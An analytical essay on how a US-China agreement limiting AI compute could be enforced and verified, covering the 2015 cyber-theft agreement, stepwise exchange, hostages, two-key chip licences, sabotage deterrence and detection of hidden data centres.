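The best evidence that concern for reputation can help enforce agreements comes from finance. In a 2007 history of government borrowing over three centuries, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that lenders charged untested governments more interest than those with a good record, then lowered the rate as the newcomers kept paying. Lenders were also more forgiving of a government that defaulted in a depression than of one that could have paid.

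In 2000, Beth Simmons published a study of governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons found that governments were more likely to comply if others in their region did, and attributed this more to competition for business than to pressure from the Fund. But Jana von Stein re-examined the question in 2005 and concluded that the promise itself had little effect, because most of the governments that signed would have complied anyway.

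These findings carry over poorly to security. When a government misses a bond payment, its lenders know at once, many other lenders can judge what happened, and the government will probably need to borrow again. A hidden data centre may go undetected for years, and a successful breakout might leave the cheater with no need for another agreement. A closer comparison is a promise China and the United States have already made to each other about secret digital conduct.

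### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

For years, Chinese hackers had been stealing American companies' trade secrets. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with hacking Westinghouse, US Steel and other firms. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for such theft, and that summer the press reported that his administration was ready to use them against Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, says that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. Fortune (2015) reported that the administration put the sanctions on hold but kept them available.

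*President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), a White House fact sheet dated 25 September, lists the terms. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with investigations. Ministers would review those responses twice a year, with a hotline for disputes over them. The two governments would also set up a group of senior experts to discuss norms for cyberspace.

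The agreement provided for no inspections, adjudicator or penalties. It also did not prohibit ordinary spying. A government that stole a jet engine design could say it wanted the design for its air force, and one that had only tolerated the thieves could say it had not knowingly supported them.

Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups did fall. The most detailed count is in *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, an American security company. From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and identified 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them into American networks. Its monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported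 that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

FireEye's count may have missed some intrusions, because the company could see them only where it had customers or other sources, and skilled hackers may have escaped its notice. Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms within three weeks of the agreement.

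### Why the hacking fell

Concern for its reputation for keeping promises cannot explain why China's decline began, because China had not yet made the promise. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and almost half of the decline had happened by July 2015. Another drop came just before Xi's visit, when Beijing had an obvious reason to avoid embarrassment.

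American pressure fits the timing better. The decline began around the time of the charges against the five officers, and Meng flew to Washington when sanctions looked close. According to The Diplomat (2018), a US counterintelligence report that year implied that the agreement may have had its intended effect. Even if it did, Beijing may have feared sanctions more than losing its good reputation.

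FireEye also points to changes inside China, where Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for private ends. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, gives this explanation the most weight because the penalties Washington had imposed or threatened were not large. American exposure of the hacking may have helped mainly by showing Xi what his own hackers were doing. If so, publicity reduced the hacking because it served Xi's own aims.

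China may instead have moved the work to people who were better at hiding it. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may already have planned to shift commercial spying from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. Its promise to stop would then have brought a diplomatic success just as the hackers who were easier to detect were leaving. Under a compute agreement, a government could similarly close the clusters that others knew about and build new ones that were harder to detect.

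The data cannot separate these explanations. Pressure and Xi's reforms probably account for most of the early fall, while a wish to keep the promise could have helped keep the numbers low after September 2015. China also made a similar agreement with Britain, joined the G20 in accepting the rule in November 2015, and made a parallel pledge to Australia in 2017, which gave it more to lose if it went back to stealing.

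### What China paid for breaking it

In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, although attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. China's foreign ministry replied that the accusation had no factual basis, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. Segal and Laskai suggest that hacking returned either because Beijing had never meant to stop or because it saw little to gain from honouring the agreement once Washington had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies.

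On 20 December 2018, U.S. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein formally accused China of violating its 2015 promise. He said that two men working with the Ministry of State Security had broken into companies that store and manage other firms' data, with victims in at least a dozen countries (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Documents and Resources Related to December 20, 2018 Press Conference* (2018) lists statements from Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Finland, Sweden and Denmark. According to SecurityWeek, Britain's foreign secretary said that the hacking broke China's promises to Britain and the G20.

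Even so, the violation was hard to prove. Eight months earlier, CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, had found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that clearly violated the agreement's terms, because their wording left a large grey area.

China suffered little traceable harm from breaking its promise. Segal and Laskai thought the hackers Washington had charged were unlikely ever to stand trial. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked tougher financial sanctions over the December case, according to two people quoted in BloombergQuint's *Hacking Case Adds to Trump's China Campaign and Trade Deal Risks*. The United States did impose tariffs on $250 billion of Chinese imports that year, but cyber theft was only one of four issues in the trade investigation behind the dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service. Tariffs are also a form of retaliation, so they would not show that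 China had lost reputation even if hacking had been the only complaint.

Some countries did become more cautious. Australia, for example, kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018, but it acted before the December accusation, and it was worried about what the Chinese government could order a supplier to do. The United States signed another deal with China, the Phase One trade agreement, only thirteen months after Rosenstein's speech, and that deal included promises on intellectual property. Unlike the 2015 agreement, it allowed penalties, so distrust may have affected the terms.

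Washington still seems to weigh hacking against trade. In December 2025 it reportedly dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a huge spying campaign against telecommunications companies, to protect the trade truce. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*). Spying of that kind would not necessarily have broken the 2015 promise, but if the report is right, the United States was unwilling to risk its trade with China even over a major grievance.

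In 2018, the hacking became public and several governments blamed China, which completed the first two steps of a reputational penalty. The penalty mostly failed at the third step, because those governments went on dealing with China much as before. An AI violation would frighten them more, and they might react more strongly, but they would also have even more reason to keep talking to the violator.

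### What a state expecting to win has to lose

Finke argues that, unless the members of an AI agreement could shut off each other's chips, their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers an agreement with verification but no enforcement in the chips, but predicts that states would comply because others would retaliate against a violation, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. The history of the 2015 agreement fits the retaliation view better, since Beijing negotiated under threat of sanctions and later faced few consequences for breaking its promise.

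Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. A country whose AI could do most skilled work might need fewer foreign goods and partners, though it would still need some imports, such as gallium. A state that expected a decisive lead might conclude that it would soon not need other states to trust it at all.

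One can test this objection by adding reputation to Gan's example. Let $L$ be the loss of reputation from a breakout, on the same scale as the other payoffs. A breakout that the other side catches in time costs the cheater all of $L$. A successful one also becomes public once the winner uses its advantage, but the winner may care less. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the loss that still matters to it, from 0 if it needs nobody to 1 if it needs others as much as before. With $p$ again the chance of a finding in time, cheating does not pay when

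$$p\,(R-L) + (1-p)(T-\lambda L) \leq C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \geq \frac{T-C-\lambda L}{T-R+(1-\lambda)L}.$$

Without reputation, the required chance of detection is 32 percent. With it, the figures are:

| Loss of reputation $L$ | Winner needs nobody ($\lambda=0$) | Half the loss still matters ($\lambda=0.5$) | All of it still matters ($\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 29% | 27% |
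| 0.5 | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 14% | 0% |

If the winner still needed everyone's trust, a large enough loss of reputation could deter a breakout without monitoring, unlike penalties that depend on early detection, because success would expose the cheater. But the loss would have to be 0.7, and a country's total expected payoff from a race is only 1.0. If the loss is closer to 0.1, which seems more consistent with what happened after 2018, reputation makes little difference even if the winner still cares about it.

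The objection also assumes that a state knows it will win. Real governments would be guessing, and those that failed would still be distrusted afterwards. In Gan's simulation, even a follower that breaks out on the first day stays in second place. A cautious government would therefore still care somewhat about its reputation late in the race. An overconfident government, the kind an agreement most needs to deter, might not care at all.

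A state's rivals can also foresee that it may stop caring about its reputation. If Beijing expected American leaders to abandon their promises once they were a year from a decisive lead, it would start preparing well before that year began. By Guzman's reasoning, the eventual violation would then do little damage to the United States' reputation, because everyone had expected it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines a crisis in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree to slow development, with most of the monitoring in the United States. In this scenario, Washington accepts limits because of the threat of war, not out of concern for its reputation.

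A government gains little from a smaller violation, such as filing a declaration late or leaving an awkward result out of a test report, and it expects to deal with the other side for years. Because the temptation is small, others expect the government to comply, and it would lose some trust if it didn't. It could still limit the damage by blaming a careless official or company.

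## Designs that reduce the gain from cheating

The two states could write the agreement so that a cheater gains less from a successful breakout, or can't proceed without the other side's help. Penalties and damage to reputation don't reduce that gain, and a government that expects to gain enough will accept them. Designs that do reduce it would put much of the protection in place before anyone cheated, so less would depend on the injured state's willingness to respond afterwards.

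### Exchange in small steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who each promise a large gift to charity if the other gives the same. The first to pay may find that the other doesn't. If they divide the gifts into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith without risking more than one payment.

Iran and six world powers used this method in their interim nuclear deal of November 2013. Iran got back $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in instalments over six months, while it diluted or converted its most highly enriched uranium. If Iran had stopped, the powers could have withheld the rest of the money.

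A compute agreement could similarly start in small steps. Suppose each country has the equivalent of a million H100s to move into monitored data centres. If both promise to move them all at once and one holds back, the cheater keeps a million unmonitored chips while the other has none. If they move 50,000 at a time, and each stops when the other does, cheating leaves a gap of only 50,000 chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest a version for chips that their owners can lock to a set of rules for a fixed time, with the two countries taking turns to lock another batch.

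Gan's example shows why this helps. Compared with mutual restraint, a cheater gains 0.7 from a successful breakout and loses 1.5 from a race. This goes beyond Gan's model, but if the two countries could divide the whole arrangement into ten equal steps, a cheater at any step would gain 0.07 and lose 0.15 for each step still to come. At the first step, it would lose 1.35 to gain 0.07. At the ninth it would lose 0.15, which is still more than it would gain, but at the tenth it would lose nothing.

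If both governments expect cheating at the last of ten steps, neither can protect future cooperation by complying at the ninth, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. The usual remedy is to avoid having a known last step. Petrie and colleagues propose that each party renew its commitment some time before the old one expires, so that a failure to renew gives a warning while the limits are still in force. Finke also envisages relaxing an agreement gradually, by raising the training limit in a series of steps.

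Small steps work badly when the advantage at stake can't be divided into small parts. A country that has put 95 percent of its chips under monitoring may still have enough left for a decisive training run if algorithms have improved. Knowledge is even harder to exchange in small steps, because a state that has shared a method of testing models can't take it back. It is also hard to agree on what counts as an equal step, because the United States has far more chips than China. It would therefore put far more at risk if both countries placed the same percentage under monitoring. If they placed the same number, all of China's chips would be monitored while most American chips were still unmonitored.

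### Hostages

A hostage is something valuable that one party gives the other as security for a promise. Rulers once exchanged relatives for this purpose. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea to business. For example, a buyer that wants a supplier to build a specialised factory can put up a bond that it loses if it backs out of the deal.

A deposit has an advantage over a tariff because the injured state already holds the asset and doesn't have to hurt its own importers. The cheater also loses the asset even if its breakout succeeds, as long as the injured state can still keep it. With Gan's payoffs, a deposit worth 0.1 therefore has the same effect as a reputational loss of 0.1 that the cheater bears in full even if it wins. This lowers the required chance of detection from 32 percent to 27 percent.

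Money is the simplest deposit, but governments have recent reason to be wary of leaving it with a rival. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia had not offered the reserves as a guarantee, and the risk of losing them did not prevent the invasion. But the freeze showed other governments how quickly they could lose access to money held abroad.

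Williamson also warned that the holder may want to keep the hostage. In his illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally is better off offering the one the captor will find less attractive. Working AI chips stored on the other side's soil would be very bad hostages, because the holder could seize them and use them in an AI race. Chips that the holder can switch off but not use would be better, but a rival would still be tempted to switch them off, because slowing the other side would help it in the race.

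The United States already holds a hostage of sorts from China, because the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are subject to American rules. Washington tightened those rules in November 2026, although there was no AI agreement for China to have broken. A hostage encourages good behaviour only if its owner expects good behaviour to keep it safe. Each side would therefore need to hold a hostage of similar value, so that a government that abused what it held would put its own at risk.

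### A chip licence that needs two keys

The most ambitious proposal, a security system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), builds a penalty for tampering into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues intend it as a substitute for a trusted third party. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that handles everything going in or out. This processor could sign statements about the work, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the model. It could also run software that blocks forbidden work. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that erases the secret signing keys and perhaps blows tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip.

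One use of such hardware is a licence that runs out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a related design in detail, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip in place of a single guarantee processor. Petrie leaves open who would issue the licences. If a chip in a Chinese data centre needed signatures from both governments, the process might look like this:

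1. When the chip powers on, each security block has an allowance of zero, and the chip can do no useful work.
2. Each block generates a long random number, and the data centre sends these numbers to Beijing and Washington.
3. If each government is satisfied with the site, it uses its secret key to sign a licence for each number.
4. The blocks check both signatures against public keys built into their circuits, then add, say, a week's worth of operations to their allowances.
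5. Every operation reduces an allowance by one. A block whose allowance reaches zero halts a small but essential part of the chip until the next licence arrives.

The random numbers change each time, so an old licence cannot be reused. If Washington found an undeclared cluster, it could stop signing, and the declared Chinese chips would halt within about a week of normal use. American chips would likewise need Beijing's signature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares such shared control to distributing a veto.

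The licence has to expire on its own because an owner could block a signal telling the chip to stop. If it expires after a set number of operations, there is a small loophole: an owner can save up allowance by leaving chips idle. Expiry on a set date closes the loophole but needs a reliable clock inside the hardware, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the requirements for a guarantee processor.

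A government planning a breakout could not count on its declared chips for longer than one licence period, so it would need enough hidden capacity to finish without them. Plan A estimates that such a breakout would take more than ten years. If that is right, the breakout could not succeed during a five-year pause, even if nobody noticed it.

### Proving compliance or blocking violations

Governments could also use this hardware without giving anyone a veto, through a verification agreement in which it only proves what the chips have done. Either government could still order forbidden work, but the other would soon know. In a blocking agreement, the hardware blocks forbidden work, and both governments must sign any change to the rules. Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each country locks its own chips to agreed rules for a fixed period and can't unlock them early.

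Blocking sounds safer, but in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable. They count keeping the agreement as worth 1 to each state, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe as worth 0. Let $V_w$ be the value of winning a race, $d$ the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and $a$ the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement holds if

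$$V_w\,(1-d)\,a < 1.$$

If $V_w$ is 1.5 and $d$ is 10 percent, neither state gains by defecting as long as $a$ is below 74 percent. An even race would put $a$ at 50 percent, so defecting first would have to bring a large advantage. Other values give these limits on $a$:

| Value of winning ($V_w$) | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
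| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

A limit below 50 percent means that a government would rather race on even terms than keep the agreement, so even instant detection would not save it. The result therefore depends heavily on $V_w$. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They think a government content with what it has would put $V_w$ near 1, while one that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10. (Their appendix says that defection never pays if the chance of catastrophe is above $1/V_w$, but their inequality gives $1-1/V_w$, which is one third when $V_w$ is 1.5.)

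Fast verification keeps $a$ close to 50 percent because the other state can restart at once. Blocking could raise $a$, because if one government secretly found a way around the block, its rival's chips would still be locked when the rival found out. Blocking is safer only if a short burst of forbidden work could be decisive. With near-real-time verification, the cheater might have only hours to do that work, and Aarne and Petrie do not find it plausible at present that this would be enough.

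That figure of a few hours depends on the cheater using monitored chips and the other government reacting immediately. Under verification, both countries also keep large numbers of unlocked chips, which they could switch to forbidden work overnight if the agreement collapsed.

### How mature the hardware is

None of these designs is ready for use between rival states. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated flexHEG and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. It gave its lowest rating, speculative, to shared control of training runs using keys held by several parties. Open questions include who manages the keys and what happens when one signatory doesn't respond.

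The same survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters built into chips, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If they started at the end of 2026, the hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is too late for the agreement Plan A schedules for 2029, but in time for the pause in 2035.

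A cruder version might arrive sooner. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one form of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Existing security features could also support a licence enforced by firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Under one RAND scheme, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1 percent of its normal performance. A determined state could defeat firmware more easily than new circuits, though firmware is easier to install.

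Engineers are also working on milder responses than a complete shutdown. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, slowed a simulated Nvidia A100 by restricting its memory system. Cutting one resource to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80 percent, and the added circuitry was tiny. Two governments could use such a control to respond to a minor breach, or while they investigated a suspected one. But the tests covered running models, not training them, and nobody has yet built the circuits into a real chip.

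The hardware closest to wide use only reports where a chip is. In late 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A bill to make chipmakers track their products had passed the last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence package but was not yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both steps serve American export controls. They may speed up the engineering but could also make Beijing more suspicious of anything that reports from inside a chip.

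### Old chips and home-made chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips made before the new hardware arrives could run for years with few or no guarantees. If total computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, and every new chip carried the hardware, old chips would supply only about 6 percent of the total after two years. Freezing the stock of chips as part of a pause would keep the response window from shrinking, but the old chips' share would then stay the same unless owners replaced them.

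The fallback is to put old chips where the other side can watch them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which all AI chips sit in monitored facilities and operators switch off any whose work inspectors can't verify. The two governments can then cut power to a whole building from one point without special circuitry. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements covered in the paper, four included kill switches and three included licences enforced by firmware. Powering down the building could back up any of them, but the host government would still control the power supply.

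A state that makes its own AI chips can also make them without the hardware. Aarne and Petrie accept that such a state could gradually leave a blocking agreement, but argue that the others would have time to react while it built up a new stock of chips. That holds only if the others notice the production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, secret factories can't make frontier AI chips today because the process is too large and complex. That would change if dangerous work needed fewer or simpler chips.

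The chips China makes openly are the more immediate difficulty. Assessments cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* range from China being generations behind in key chipmaking equipment to Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Either way, under a two-key licence, China would have to install the circuits in its own chips and let American inspectors verify this, and the United States would have to accept Chinese inspectors in return.

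### Tampering and dependence on the other side's suppliers

A government trying to unlock chips in its possession would have excellent laboratories and plenty of time. One hardware specialist interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module, a device built to protect secret keys, that they had got hold of. Adding stronger protection to the AI chip itself can also delay production or reduce performance. The paper therefore favours separate verification hardware that can be designed for security alone.

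Petrie tries to slow tampering by forcing an attacker to disable most of a chip's security blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, then repeat the work on every chip. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100's area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also says that a state could edit a few chips in a laboratory but not thousands. It treats a hidden flaw inserted at the design stage or in the factory as the greater concern, because one flaw could compromise a whole production run.

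Inspectors could look for such a flaw by taking apart a random sample of chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who examined one chip in every thousand would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one altered chip if 1,000 had been altered, and a chance above 99 percent if 5,000 had. It would therefore be hard to alter enough chips for secret large-scale training without detection, provided that the inspectors recognised the flaw. Stealing a model is easier, since breaking into a single chip that holds the weights may be enough. A software flaw could be more dangerous still, because it might unlock many chips at once.

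Both governments would also worry about who made the lock. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. A Chinese leader might reasonably suspect that the US government could override the Chinese key on a chip designed in California.

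Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make its own guarantee processor, with the chip working only if both processors gave the same answer. Each side could also build one of two nested sealed enclosures. A backdoor in one layer would be of little use without the other side's cooperation. The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of a chip's cost, which seems affordable if the alternative is no agreement. The joint engineering might be a harder problem, since each side's engineers would need to learn a lot about the other's most valuable technology.

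### A veto used for coercion or by mistake

Either government could abuse a veto over chips. Washington might refuse to sign licences until Beijing bought more soybeans, or Beijing might refuse until Washington loosened export controls. Either refusal could halt work at AI laboratories and at hospitals and banks that depend on AI. A government that had secretly unlocked its own chips could do even more damage, because it could disable its rival's chips by refusing to sign just as it broke out of the agreement.

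One safeguard is a minimum set of rights that nobody can revoke. Petrie and colleagues would let chips without a current licence keep operating in small clusters, or keep running models and other programs that the signatories had already approved as safe. A dispute would then halt research while ordinary services carried on. This is technically hard, and the two governments could not reliably fix a loophole in the permanent rules once the chips were in use.

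Aarne and Petrie propose a further safeguard for software that must be renewed regularly. If the signatories can't all agree on a new version, some fraction of them can extend the old one. With only two signatories, this safeguard largely disappears. If either could grant an extension alone, neither would have a veto, and if both had to agree, each could still withhold renewal for the other's chips to extract concessions. A third key-holder could break the tie, but it would be close to the neutral authority the two governments were trying to avoid.

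Accidents could look like coercion. A cut cable might block licence requests, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of a signing key could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends backup keys in several places, licences long enough to cover a few days' interruption, and emergency delivery by satellite or courier. Longer licences make accidents less likely to stop the chips, but they give a cheater more time before a refusal takes effect. A week might be a sensible compromise, since it would cover most outages and is short compared with the months available to respond in Gan's example.

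### Leaving each side open to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers already have a cruder form of veto. A large AI project depends on data centres, power plants and staff that a rival's hackers, spies or missiles could reach. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, others would have strong reasons to sabotage it before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. It describes responses ranging from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.

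Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM is supposed to stop the breakout itself. One can compare the two kinds of threat by extending Gan's example. Suppose that if a finding arrives in time, sabotage ends the breakout, returns both states to mutual restraint and costs the cheater $D$. With $p$ again the chance of a finding in time, cheating does not pay when

$$p \geq \frac{T-C}{T-C+D}.$$

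If $D$ is 0.5, the required chance of detection is 58 percent, compared with 32 percent when a finding leads to a race. Clean, limited sabotage therefore deters less, because the cheater can return to the agreement. But the victim prefers sabotage to racing, which makes the threat more credible, and an attempted breakout is less likely to lead to a race. The calculation leaves out any risk that sabotage starts a war.

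Critics of MAIM doubt that a government would know when to act, because the same data centre can be used to serve customers one week and for dangerous research the next. If the threshold for acting is low, states will sabotage ordinary business, and if it is high, they may act too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states can clarify the threshold. They single out projects in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement, since these could produce a sudden and very large lead. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but rivals have the most trouble seeing what happens inside a company's computers.

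An attack could also escalate. A government whose power plants fail during a crisis may retaliate before it learns whether the attacker was targeting only AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and explain in advance how their responses would escalate. These measures would reduce the danger, but a missile strike on a remote data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would still be an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

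States can also bury their data centres or spread the work over many sites. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger nuclear programme in secret. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow, and months later inspectors still could not account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Defenders of MAIM argue that a frontier AI project needs so much power, equipment and staff that hiding it would be difficult. They add that sabotage doesn't have to do permanent damage, because repeated delays could prevent a decisive lead. Their argument seems plausible for the largest projects today, but less so as the computing power needed for a given capability falls.

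An agreement could help keep both sides vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could feel safe from retaliation, and a compute agreement could similarly forbid buried or undeclared data centres. However, it would be strange to ask a government to promise to leave its data centres vulnerable, especially when it also has to protect them from terrorists and thieves.

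Aarne and Petrie present the licence veto as a less dangerous version of the same standoff. Withholding a signature destroys nothing, and a government can reverse it in minutes once the dispute is over. But the veto works only on chips that have the required hardware, whereas sabotage can target any site that a government knows about.

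## What each side can verify about the other's computing

A government can respond to a rival's cheating by withholding a licence or sabotaging a project only if it knows about the cheating, and its ability to detect it depends largely on how much hardware the cheating needs. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 80,000 American homes, and needs buildings, cooling plant and power lines that a satellite can photograph. Software leaves no such traces, and an engineer can memorise a better training method and take it elsewhere. To verify compliance, each side therefore starts with the other's chips and tries to infer the software from what the chips are doing.

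Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities compliant, tracking new chips into those facilities, and finding hidden computing capacity. The eight proposals they compared deal mostly with facilities already under monitoring, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could, as a last resort, halt production at a handful of plants. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the United States would check that China was policing its own plants, or the reverse, and two rivals without a neutral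 inspectorate would need a way to do this.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has catalogued the largest data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner does not always reveal where the chips are. It could attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, but not to a particular company.

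Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with sales records and spies should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the remainder, which would still leave about a million chips, or around 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. Plan A aims to leave only 1.5 percent hidden, or about 300,000 chips at today's numbers.

Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. The main giveaway is the cooling equipment, which looks less and less unusual as a site shrinks. The times in this table assume, as before, that training gets half of a chip's peak performance:

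| Hidden H100s | What shows from outside | Time for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP | Time for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant and power supply | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 8 months | 2 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 6 years | 23 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 63 years | 8 months |

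A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP. If a dangerous model needs a run of that size, a side that wants to cheat quickly needs at least 10,000 chips, and satellites have a good chance of finding them. If $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough, the chips can fit in a shipping container.

Better algorithms move the world from the first case towards the second. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in about four and a half years, which is less than the length of the pause in Plan A. Restrictions on research would slow the fall, but probably not stop it. The search would get much harder as smaller data centres became sufficient. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide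 at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 MW, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power that 100 H100s need. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smaller sites.

Falling compute requirements weaken the other two tasks much less. An inspector can watch a known chip just as well when a violation takes 100 chips as when it takes 10,000, though there will be more operators worth watching. But the inspector has to find a hidden chip before watching it, and each chip outside the system becomes more useful to a cheater every year.

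These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a cheater could put one inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or bury it and pump the heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that the 10 MW figure rests on a single study using public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

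More exotic hiding places seem less worrying. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run 100,000 H100s under the sea, but could hide them more easily in other ways. An underwater site would be hard to detect once finished, but its construction would be easy to notice. A mine would be easier to maintain, and the state could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

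*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips and their supply chain because buildings are an unreliable guide to computing capacity. Developers are getting better at splitting a training run among distant sites, so several modest data centres could together do the work of a large one. Discrepancies in sales records would be evidence of missing chips, no matter how many buildings housed them.

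### How inspectors would check declared work

Chinese inspectors checking a month of work at a declared American data centre would need to confirm that the operator's account of each job is true and that the chips did nothing else.

The operator first logs the code, data and settings for each job and, for training, saves regular snapshots of the weights. It keeps these records but gives the inspectors a hash of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. The inspectors therefore learn no secrets, but they can tell if the operator later changes the log.

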